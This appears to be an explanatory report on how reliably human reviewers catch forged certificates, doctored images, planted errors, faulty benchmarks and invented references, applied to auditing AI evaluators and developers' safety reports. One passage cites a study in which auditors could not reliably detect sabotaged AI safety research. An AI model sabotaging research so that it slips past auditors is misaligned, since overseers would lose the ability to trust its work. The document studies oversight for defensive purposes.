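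*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a similar pattern in Bird and colleagues' study of disguised handwriting. Professionals were correct on 73 per cent of trials, wrong on 4 per cent and inconclusive on the rest. Novices were correct on 80 per cent but wrong on 12 per cent. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the professionals were more skilled or only more cautious, because novices might also have made fewer errors if the researchers had told them to answer only when very sure.

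The largest study of practising examiners, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), had no lay comparison group. In it, 86 examiners compared digital images of handwriting over about ten months. When the samples came from different people, the examiners concluded 3.1 per cent of the time that one person had written both, and another 4.8 per cent of the time that one person had "probably" written both. For most of the definite errors, they rated the comparison as easy. Eight examiners made more than half of these errors. Error rates were higher when the two writers were twins.

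The error rate depends on which answers are counted. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that inconclusive answers should be left out of the total, which raises the rate from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent, and that wrong "probable" answers should count as errors. Together, these changes would bring the rate to about 9 per cent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that their figures don't count inconclusive results as correct either, and that examiners mean different things by definite and probable conclusions. Kukucka's higher figure is arguably more useful to someone relying on an examiner's report, since a mistaken "probably genuine" may be enough for them to accept the document.

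None of these rates measures how often examiners detect forged certificates. Hicklin and colleagues did not include signatures or deliberately distorted writing. Examiners also need known samples to compare, and a scan loses some of the features they rely on. Most certificates that an AI evaluator sends to a client will presumably be PDFs. A forger can paste in an image of the official's real signature from another document, and an examiner would correctly conclude that the official wrote the signature.

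### Altered and AI-generated documents

A forger who changes the date on a scanned certificate is editing an image, and people miss many such edits. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed 707 people ten photographs each, half of them altered. Participants judged 66 per cent of the photographs correctly and caught 60 per cent of the altered ones. In a second experiment, 659 people judged 62 per cent of a new set correctly and caught 65 per cent of the altered ones.

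Participants detected physically impossible changes to photos, such as shadows that implied two suns, more often than plausible ones, such as an added boat or a removed wrinkle. Changing a certificate's expiry date from 2026 to 2028 is a plausible change, because either date is physically possible. Even participants who correctly called a photo altered often could not point to the change.

A forger can also use an AI model to generate the whole image. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 laypeople on photographs like those submitted in small legal disputes, half real and half AI-generated. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. They were suspicious of receipts and lists, the category closest to certificates, missing 29 per cent of the fakes but calling 51 per cent of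 the real ones fake. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users judged portraits and similar photographs with 54 per cent accuracy, but the experiment used only difficult cases and no documents.

Software also misses many fakes. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real image fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from one of the strongest generators. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Natural Images* that the average AUROC of existing detectors fell by more than 7 per cent when the images showed documents instead of natural scenes. Training the detectors on documents closed part of the gap.

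No published experiment seems to have tested how well people spot forged diplomas or professional certificates. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a collection of AI-generated images for testing detection, includes credentials. One prompt asked for a greyscale scan of an acceptance document from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, with the slightly uneven contrast of an office copier. A forger could make the same request so that a blurry seal or odd shading looks like a scanning flaw. People also have little practice at examining documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) points out that most people see faces every day but rarely study the printing, paper and security features of documents.

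The closest experiment to a test of forged certificates concerns loan applications. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to edit 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips, tax forms and similar PDFs. The agents replaced the holders' identities with those of three invented applicants and left the amounts, dates and layouts unchanged. The editing introduced some contradictions, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, which the researchers knowingly kept. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files. They knew the work was for research but not that the documents had been altered.

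Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". In 14 (10.6 per cent), the reviewer gave a reason that pointed to a real edit, always account or taxpayer numbers that did not agree. No reviewer found an edit by its appearance. Some complained of inconsistent backgrounds on savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. Reviewers reported the contradiction in 9 of the 23 cases where it was inside a single file, and in 5 of the 78 where finding it required comparing two files. They identified no edits in the 31 files without a contradiction.

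The 10.6 per cent figure is not a reliable hit rate for loan reviewers, let alone for AI auditors. The study used three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30, and included no genuine files, so it could not show how often they would raise false alarms. The researchers also work for a company that develops products for detecting document fraud. How the reviewers caught forgeries is more informative than how often they did. An official checking an AI evaluator could deliberately do the same by comparing the certificate number, company name and dates across the certificate, the application and the evaluator's website. But a more careful forger would make these details match, and Ren and colleagues warn that agreement cannot prove where a document came from.

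### How diploma fraud comes to light

Most known cases of diploma fraud were discovered through tips, undercover purchases and issuers' records. In January 2023, the US Department of Justice announced charges against 25 people over the sale of more than 7,600 nursing diplomas by three schools in Florida. The schools trained real students but also sold diplomas and transcripts to people who had not completed the courses. Buyers used these to sit the national licensing examination, and those who passed could obtain a real nursing licence. Federal officials told reporters that the investigation began with a tip.

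An employer who examined one of these diplomas would have seen real school stationery, and one who telephoned the school might have reached the people selling the diplomas. The state board would have truthfully confirmed the licence, because it had issued it based on the diploma. Someone can use a false credential to get a genuine one, and employers usually check only the later document.

Worthless issuers are easier to expose if someone looks up the school. In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on federal employees with degrees from diploma mills and other unaccredited schools. It asked such schools for their records and found 463 federal employees in the files of three of them. The GAO believed the true number was higher. These employees had not forged their degrees, so an expert on printing or signatures would have had no reason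 to object to them.

Looking up the school's accreditation may not be enough, because the accreditor can be fake too. In 2015, *The New York Times* reported that Axact, a Pakistani software company, ran a network of fictitious universities and fictitious bodies that accredited them. A reviewer therefore has to check who recognizes each accreditor until they reach a body whose authority they can confirm independently, such as a government ministry.

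### Asking the issuer

Source confirmation means asking the supposed issuer whether a document is genuine, through a contact that the reviewer found independently. It doesn't require any skill at spotting forgeries, but it does require the reviewer to keep the holder out of the exchange:

1. The reviewer reads the document to learn who supposedly issued it, and ignores any telephone number, link or QR code on it.
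2. The reviewer finds the issuer's contact details in an independent place, such as a government register, and checks that the issuer has the authority to grant the credential.
3. The reviewer writes to the issuer directly and asks it to state from its own records who holds the certificate, what it covers and when it expires.
4. The issuer replies directly to the reviewer.
5. The reviewer compares the reply with the document, and treats the credential as unconfirmed if no reply comes.

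In the third step, asking for the record is better than sending a copy and asking whether it looks right. An official asked to recognise their own scanned signature might do little better than the participants in Kazmierczyk and Turner's experiment.

Financial auditors use the same method to check that a company's money exists. ISA 505, the international auditing standard on confirmations, requires auditors to choose whom to ask, send the request themselves and have the reply sent directly to them. Two large frauds succeeded for years partly because auditors relied on confirmations that the company or its associates could forge.

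Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, had received documents confirming the balances. In June 2020, both banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. In earlier years, the money had supposedly been at a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and its trustee instead of asking that bank directly. The trustee was part of the arrangement EY was supposed to be checking, so his documents were not independent evidence.

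The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2003 that auditors had approved the accounts of a Cayman Islands subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, after receiving a forged letter confirming that the subsidiary held billions of euros at Bank of America. The bank account did not exist. Press reports said that the auditors had sent their request for confirmation through Parmalat's own mail, which gave the forgers the chance to intercept it and write the reply. The fraud collapsed after Bank of America said that the letter was not authentic.

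Sellers of false degrees have used the same trick. When GAO investigators bought degrees for an invented person in 2002, the package included a telephone number that employers could call to verify them. Calling it would have left an employer more confident in the degrees than making no check at all.

### An AI evaluator's accreditation

Suppose the evaluator with the ISO/IEC 17025 certificate applies to test a developer's next model for biological risks. The certificate names an accreditation body and has a QR code that opens a page showing a green tick. Anybody can build such a page, so the developer should first look for the accreditation body on a list of recognised bodies kept by the government or an international accreditation association. If the body is not listed, it is probably either a real organisation whose accreditation is worthless or one that a forger invented.

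If the body is on the list, the developer can go from the list, rather than the certificate, to the body's public directory and search it, then write to the body if the entry is unclear. A forged certificate will have no matching entry, while a borrowed one will have an entry under a different legal name or address. This check could take minutes, and California's officials could also run it before adding an auditor's certifications to the state's public registry.

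If an evaluator obtained its certificate by fraud, an auditor who checked with the accreditation body would not find out, because the body would truthfully confirm the certificate. To catch the fraud, somebody has to test the evaluator's work. Testing laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows. A developer could do something similar by giving the evaluator a small model that it had trained to have, or to lack, a certain capability. An evaluator that had invented its test records might fail, but so might an honest one that was bad at the work.

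The developer also has to check what the accreditation covers. Accreditation applies to particular kinds of test, which the accreditation body lists in a schedule to the certificate. An evaluator accredited to test software security could display its certificate while offering to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. The certificate would be genuine and the issuer would confirm it, so the developer would discover the problem only by comparing the schedule with the tests the evaluator proposes to run.

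## False and mistaken claims in technical reports

Reviewers can check a doubtful certificate with the body that supposedly issued it, but they usually have no outside party to ask about a technical report, because the developer who wrote it also ran the tests. They have to judge from the report itself whether the method was sound and the numbers are believable. Scientific journals have long relied on experts to make such judgments, and since the 1990s a few have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

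### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a clinical trial of a migraine drug and wrote a paper about it containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent the paper to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not realise that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. The 15 reviewers (about 7 per cent) who recommended accepting the paper had found only 17 per cent of the major errors.

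Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and introduced eight weaknesses. Of the 420 reviewers they approached, 221 sent a report, commenting on an average of two weaknesses each. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected this average. The researchers found no significant differences between any of the groups, including one that did not know it was in an experiment, so reviewers' awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the low scores.

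The largest experiment also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers about ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. They were unpaid, knew the papers were part of a study, and had three weeks for each review. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package with exercises, and a control group received neither. They received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

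On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the difference between the trained groups and the control group was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and for the number of comparisons. The improvement on the second paper was significant, although *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) describes the experiment as finding no significant improvement from training. Trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors in that second paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later review, pooled four trials of training and feedback with 616 reviewers and found no overall effect on the quality of their reports, although the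 results varied a good deal between trials.

| Experiment | Reviews received | Major errors planted | Average found per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | About a third |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 (all "weaknesses") | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 2.58 to 3.0 (29 to 33%) |

Some errors were much easier to find than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second analysis of the same experiment, reports that reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is a textbook mistake. They were worse at noticing errors in a study's context, such as a poor justification for doing it. According to Houghton, they found only about one of the five minor errors.

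These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist who had unknowingly reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s doctored papers recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the editors never asked. A reviewer like that would score three, however many errors they could have found. But if most low scores came from reviewers who stopped early, those who rejected a paper should have listed fewer errors than those who didn't, and Schroter and colleagues found that they listed more. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased assignment of patients, compared with less than 40 per cent of the others. The fifteen reviewers in Baxt's study who accepted the paper also had no reason to stop early.

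Reviewers were better at judging a paper as a whole than at listing its faults. Seventy per cent of the *BMJ* reviewers who stayed in the experiment recommended rejecting the first paper. An overall verdict may be all an editor needs, but an AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which test result it can't rely on.

Some of those rejections may reflect a readiness to criticise more than skill. Every paper in these experiments was badly flawed, and nobody sent the same reviewers a sound version to measure their false-alarm rate.

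Three reviewers working independently, each with a 29 per cent chance of finding any given error, would together find about 64 per cent of the errors, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

A paper's conclusion can also affect how hard reviewers look for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each received one of two versions of a trial report. The treatment made a difference in only one version. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference (0.85 on average, against 0.41) and gave the positive version a higher score for its methods, even though the methods were identical. A reviewer of an AI evaluation who hopes the model is safe could be less inclined to question how the evaluators reached that conclusion.

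Journals have also accepted entirely invented papers. In 2013, John Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, sent versions of an invented and obviously flawed study of a cancer drug to 304 journals that charge authors a fee, and 157 accepted it. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Houghton notes that journals from established publishers such as Sage and Elsevier were among those that accepted it. Many of the journals showed no sign of having reviewed the paper, so the result is better evidence about their editors than about how well experts detect invented research.

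An AI evaluation report, like a trial report, has a method, a sample, results and a conclusion, so the low scores of medical reviewers are relevant to auditors. Auditors are usually paid, and may have more time than the *BMJ* reviewers in the training trial, who spent just under two hours on a paper on average. But the researchers had planted their errors in the text, where a careful reader could find them. A report based on invented data might contain no visible error.

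### With and without patient data

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, became known for detecting suspicious trials from their published summaries. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance, then publish a table comparing the groups' age, weight and other characteristics at the start. Any differences should be accidental. For each one, a statistician can calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Across many measurements, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean the groups are suspiciously alike, and too many near 0 mean they differ more than chance would explain.

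In 2012, Carlisle applied this method to the trials of a single researcher and reported that proper randomisation was very unlikely to have produced their data. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* reports that the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers. The method is most powerful when a researcher has published many trials, because one paper provides only a few p-values. A frontier developer publishes a handful of system cards a year, and there is no known random pattern to compare their results with.

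Carlisle's later paper, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), covers the 526 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, for 153 of them. For the other 373 he had only the summary in the manuscript. He could therefore see how much more he could detect with individual patient data.

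Carlisle judged that 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44 per cent) contained false data, compared with 6 of the 373 with only summaries (2 per cent). He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought that false data had fatally damaged it, and he put 26 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second in this category. In the spreadsheets he could see evidence that is not visible in a summary's averages, such as blocks of values copied from one set of patients to another.

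Carlisle may have missed false data in fewer than 42 per cent of the trials in the second group, because the journal did not choose at random whose spreadsheets to request. At first its editors asked for them when something seemed suspicious, and later they asked for them routinely from authors in certain countries, so the first group may have contained more false trials to begin with. If 10 per cent of the 373 trials without spreadsheets had false data, that would be about 37 trials, of which Carlisle caught 6, or 16 per cent. If only 2 per cent had false data, he may have caught them all. Both rates are consistent with his figures.

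The figures also depend on the judgement of one man, Carlisle, who decided what counted as false and what counted as fatal. He knew which trials came with spreadsheets, and no second assessor checked his decisions without knowing his conclusions. For most of the trials, nobody independently established what had happened, so some of the 67 could be honest mistakes, such as a badly pasted column. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can settle which ones are. The "44 per cent" is best read as the share of trials in which an experienced and suspicious reader found something seriously wrong.

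Later work at the same journal supports Carlisle's main point. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) concludes that identifying problematic trials often depends on individual patient data. Each problematic trial came from a single hospital or centre, and these trials tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest. Asking every author for data would remove one source of bias in such comparisons. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months from June 2023, an editor at *Anaesthesia* requested the patient data and statistical code for every trial sent to reviewers.

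Someone reading an AI evaluation report usually has only a summary of the data, as Carlisle did for the 373 trials. A reader told that a model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests can't see whether 200 of those requests were near-copies of one another, or whether the marking software counted an empty reply as a refusal.

### Errors in AI benchmarks

Developers also report how their models score on benchmarks, standard sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. A truthfully reported score can still mislead readers if the benchmark is faulty. Several of the best-known benchmarks turned out to contain many errors long after people had begun to rely on them, even though human experts had reviewed them first.

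SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source software. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. "Verified" refers to a 2024 screening in which OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three developers per problem, and threw out more than two thirds because of unclear instructions or unfair tests. For the next year and a half, companies used the benchmark to advertise their models' programming ability.

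In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since such faulty tests are bound to be common among problems that models fail. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems have no faults. Three developers had reviewed and passed each of the 82.

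OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This would raise their scores and the faulty tests would lower them, and nobody could tell from a score how much effect either had. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but its own audit later in 2026 found flaws in it too.

Errors also get through in mathematics, which should be easier to check because each problem has one right answer. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote and other mathematicians reviewed. When Epoch launched it in 2024, it had a random sample reviewed again and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of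 the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

The later figure is about eight times the earlier one, though the two are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had added problems in the meantime and some of the corrections may have been small. The second reviewers in 2024 were experts looking for mistakes, and they seem to have missed most of them. An auditor who estimates a document's error rate by having a colleague reread a sample could underestimate it in the same way.

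Sometimes the reviewers' instructions are partly to blame for mistaken claims. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 academic questions meant to be too hard for the best AI models. In 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29 per cent of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. They pointed out that reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

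Errors in a test's official answers can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model answers 85 per cent of a set of biology questions correctly, but 16 per cent of the official answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 84 per cent, so the company would not have to strengthen its safeguards. A reviewer reading the company's report would see an accurate description of the promise and a score below the threshold.

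Public benchmarks probably get more scrutiny than most tests in safety documentation, because competing companies run them and engineers look into the problems their models fail. When a developer keeps its biology or cyber tests private, far fewer people have an opportunity or a reason to notice that an answer is wrong. Those tests probably contain at least as many errors as public benchmarks.

### Invented references

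Researchers who use AI models to help write their papers sometimes cite work that doesn't exist, because the model invents a plausible title and authors and nobody looks them up. In January 2026, TechCrunch reported that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. GPTZero confirmed 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1 per cent of those it scanned.

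Several reviewers had read each paper. The NeurIPS organisers told *Fortune* that they had instructed reviewers that year to flag such references. They also said, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. GPTZero benefits from publicity about the problem, and it is not always clear whether an AI model invented a reference or a careless author garbled a real one. GPTZero might also have missed some invented references.

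Anyone can catch an invented reference by searching for its title, which takes a minute or less. But if the papers had 40 references each, the 100 invented ones were scattered among nearly 200,000, or about one in every 2,000. Few reviewers would keep searching after finding that the first 30 were real. Reviewers also tend to focus on other problems. In papers that journals later retracted, peer reviewers had been better at noticing problems with data and methods than with references or copied text. Software can search for all 200,000 titles, so searching by hand is a poor use of an auditor's time.

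Searching for titles would not expose deliberately corrupted research. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 25 auditors, who had 90 minutes per case and help from AI models. They could not reliably tell corrupted AI safety research from sound research (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.37 to 0.77).

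### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The risk reports that AI developers write serve a similar purpose. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

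The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The duct's design had been dangerous for decades, and the safety case was the best opportunity to discover this. The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire started but wrongly rated the risk there as tolerable. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

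BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that work on them remained, and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems' representatives did not make this clear when they met the ministry to present the work. QinetiQ's representative at that meeting was poorly briefed. QinetiQ had not read BAE Systems' reports, yet it supported the ministry's decision to accept them. The ministry's project team, which was supposed to question its contractor, also signed the work off.

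Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a shared assumption. Almost everybody involved thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Reviewers of an AI developer's risk report could easily reason the same way if the company's previous models had caused no disaster. The Nimrod's reviewers also failed at an earlier stage than the *BMJ*'s, who had at least read the papers they were judging. The Nimrod's reviewers should not have needed special knowledge of aircraft to notice that most of the hazards were unresolved, because BAE Systems' reports listed them.

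## Time pressure, training and experience

The Nimrod's safety case took about four years to produce, so a shortage of time can't explain why nobody challenged it. To avoid a similar failure, an oversight body could still give its reviewers more time, train them, or hire people with long experience. Researchers have tested each of these measures, mostly outside AI, and found smaller or more conditional benefits than one might expect.

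### Haste and fatigue

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) asked 80 students to compare 200 pairs of photographs. Each pair combined a good portrait with a student ID photo at least three months older, and only 15 pairs showed two different people. An on-screen gauge showed whether the students were keeping up with a target pace, which varied from an average of 10 seconds per pair to 2. Students could take longer over a hard pair if they made up the time later.

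Students' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher with a 4-second target than with a 10-second one. In a second experiment, with 60 students, it was about 5 points higher with a 4-second target than with a 6-second one. These effects may be modest partly because the students didn't use all the time they had. When the target was 8 seconds, they answered after about 3.

Session length mattered more. Between the first and last blocks of the first experiment, the share of mismatches that students spotted fell from 74 to 53 per cent, while the share of genuine pairs they accepted rose from 66 to 81 per cent. They had become readier to say that two photos showed the same person, but their ability to tell faces apart had not reliably declined. Because 37 of every 40 pairs were genuine, their overall score rose from about 67 to 79 per cent.

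The students knew that mismatches would be uncommon, which may have encouraged this drift. But Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier work in which a similar bias appeared even when half the pairs were mismatches. They also cite work in which regular rest breaks did not stop people from getting worse at spotting impostors. The second experiment showed the same shift in criterion, although the fall in mismatches spotted was not statistically significant.

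Restaurant inspectors also report fewer violations as their day goes on. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a lenient inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen could not explain the results. Inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. At that rate, they would cite about 9 per cent fewer in the fourth inspection of the day than in the first. They also cited 5.07 per cent fewer when an inspection was likely to run past the time they usually finished work.

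If anything, inspectors visited kitchens with worse records very slightly later in the day, so they were not leaving the cleaner ones for the afternoon. A harder problem is that nobody knows how many violations each kitchen really had. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors err only by missing violations, but a tired inspector might also leave out doubtful ones that should not be cited anyway.

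Each extra violation at one establishment also raised the number inspectors cited at the next by 1.51 per cent. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the later published version, estimates that inspectors would cite 11 per cent more violations if this effect were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared, so the 11 per cent does not measure fatigue alone. The carry-over between inspections suggests that an auditor who has just found a serious fault in one report may read the next one more critically.

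### Tight budgets in financial audits

AI auditors usually have days rather than seconds, which makes financial auditing a closer comparison. Accounting firms budget a number of hours for each part of an audit. In an experiment reported in *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects* (Braun, 2000), auditors under time pressure concentrated on documenting how often misstatements occurred and paid less attention to the kind of misstatement, which could point to fraud.

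A hurried auditor of a system card could make the same mistake. Suppose the auditor finds nine small errors in the test results and records that nine is acceptable for a long document. If all nine make the model look safer, their direction matters more than their number. Nine honest errors, each equally likely to go in either direction, would all favour the company only about once in 500 times.

Financial auditors also admit to cutting corners. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), using data from practising auditors, reports that corner-cutting became much more frequent as they came to see their time budgets as almost unattainable. This suggests that reducing an already tight budget may do much more damage than reducing a generous one. In a later survey, *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, auditors associated lower quality more with tight budgets than with tight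 deadlines. Both findings depend on what auditors were willing to say about themselves.

Auditors may take fewer shortcuts on the riskiest parts of their work. Coram, Ng and Woodliff, in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit*, asked auditors about two shortcuts, accepting doubtful evidence and testing only part of a selected sample. Under budget pressure, auditors were less likely to take one of these shortcuts when the risk of misstatement was high, but the same was not true of the other. Perry (2015) describes work by Glover in which time pressure helped auditors concentrate on relevant information about a client, making them less susceptible to irrelevant information.

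When time is short, an auditor can openly narrow the assessment or sign off on unfinished work, which hides the shortfall from readers. SecureBio had four days with the Astra model and openly narrowed its assessment, so its readers could see that it was limited.

### What training teaches

Training is most useful when it teaches reviewers to look for a sign that forgers leave. Research on morphed passport photos shows that training is less useful once forgers stop leaving that sign. A morph blends two people's faces into one picture. If one of them obtains a genuine passport with it, the other may be able to travel on the same passport.

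In an experiment by Robertson and colleagues (2018), people became much better at finding face morphs after reading tips to look for a ghostly outline of a second face or head of hair, and they improved further after practice with feedback. In *Face morphing attacks* (2019), Kramer, Mireku and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing these traces with image-editing software, as a determined criminal would. They wrote new tips for the edited pictures, such as looking for unusually smooth skin.

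The new training did not help. All 80 participants read the tips, and half also practised on 20 pairs of pictures, each containing one morph, and saw the right answer after each pair. They chose correctly 51 per cent of the time during practice, no better than guessing, and did not improve on a later test. In a second experiment, participants who read the tips were right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

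A third experiment tested morphs face to face. Student volunteers approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each an ID-sized photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" People accepted the morphs about half the time. Of the 470 who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned possible computer manipulation when the student asked whether there was any reason not to accept the photo. After reading the tips, people correctly identified 64 per cent of the morphs, but they also mistook 36 per cent of the genuine photos of the student for morphs.

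Kramer and colleagues then tried a simple computer model that used only the colours of the pixels. They trained it on 172 labelled pictures and tested it on 20 others, repeating this 100 times with different selections, and it was right 68 per cent of the time. The pictures must have contained usable traces of morphing that people could not see. The comparison somewhat favours the computer, because it learned from far more labelled examples than any participant saw. The same researchers also made all the morphs with the same software, so the model might do worse on morphs from other sources.

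An AI auditor who learns to recognise last year's faked evaluation reports faces the same difficulty. A course might teach auditors to be suspicious of test results that are too regular, and a forger who had taken the course could add noise. Training in how to request and check raw data should stay useful longer, because a forger can't defeat it just by editing the report. The journal reviewers described earlier had a different problem. The errors were in plain view, but training brought only a small gain that faded within months.

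### Experienced staff and specialists

Many employers treat years of service as evidence of skill. Australia's passport office was a good place to test this, because two groups of its staff compare faces. Its software compares an applicant's photo with more than a million passport photos and shows the eight most similar faces. A staff member then decides whether the applicant already has a passport under another name.

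White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave this task to 24 "reviewers", who do it as one of many checks on an application, and seven "examiners", who investigate suspected fraud in detail. The researchers also tested 48 untrained people, including students. Half the trials included an older photo of the applicant among the eight faces, and participants had 18 seconds to answer.

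| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for about eight years on average, and staff there made about 60 of these checks a day. They did no better than people who had never done the job. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the reviewers did, but would have missed every fraudulent application. The examiners had worked there for only about four years on average, although two had long experience elsewhere. Length of service did not predict accuracy in either group. Among professional ID screeners, years of experience also did not predict how many fakes they accepted.

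The examiners did better because they chose a wrong face less often when the applicant's older photo was among the eight, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick somebody when it wasn't. But when the photo was there, they were as likely as everyone else to say that it wasn't. If the only question were whether to flag an application for investigation, the examiners would have flagged about the same share of frauds as the reviewers and far fewer honest applications. Fewer false alarms are valuable when frauds are rare, but hiring specialists may not reduce the number of frauds that get through.

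White and colleagues could not say why the examiners did better. Some may have been naturally good at comparing faces and stayed in the job for that reason, even though the office had no formal selection test. They also worked beside other specialists, discussed cases and got feedback, which may have helped. Seven people are too few to separate these explanations.

Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is trustworthy only where the work contains regular patterns and people have a chance to learn them from feedback. Passport reviewers make thousands of decisions but seldom find out which were wrong, so they have little chance to learn from experience. But feedback can make people too trusting, as described earlier, unless they practise on a mixture with many known fakes.

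Specialists may also make better use of time. White and colleagues cite research in which facial examiners' advantage over students was clearest when both had longer to look. Extra days may therefore help a skilled AI auditor more than an unskilled one.

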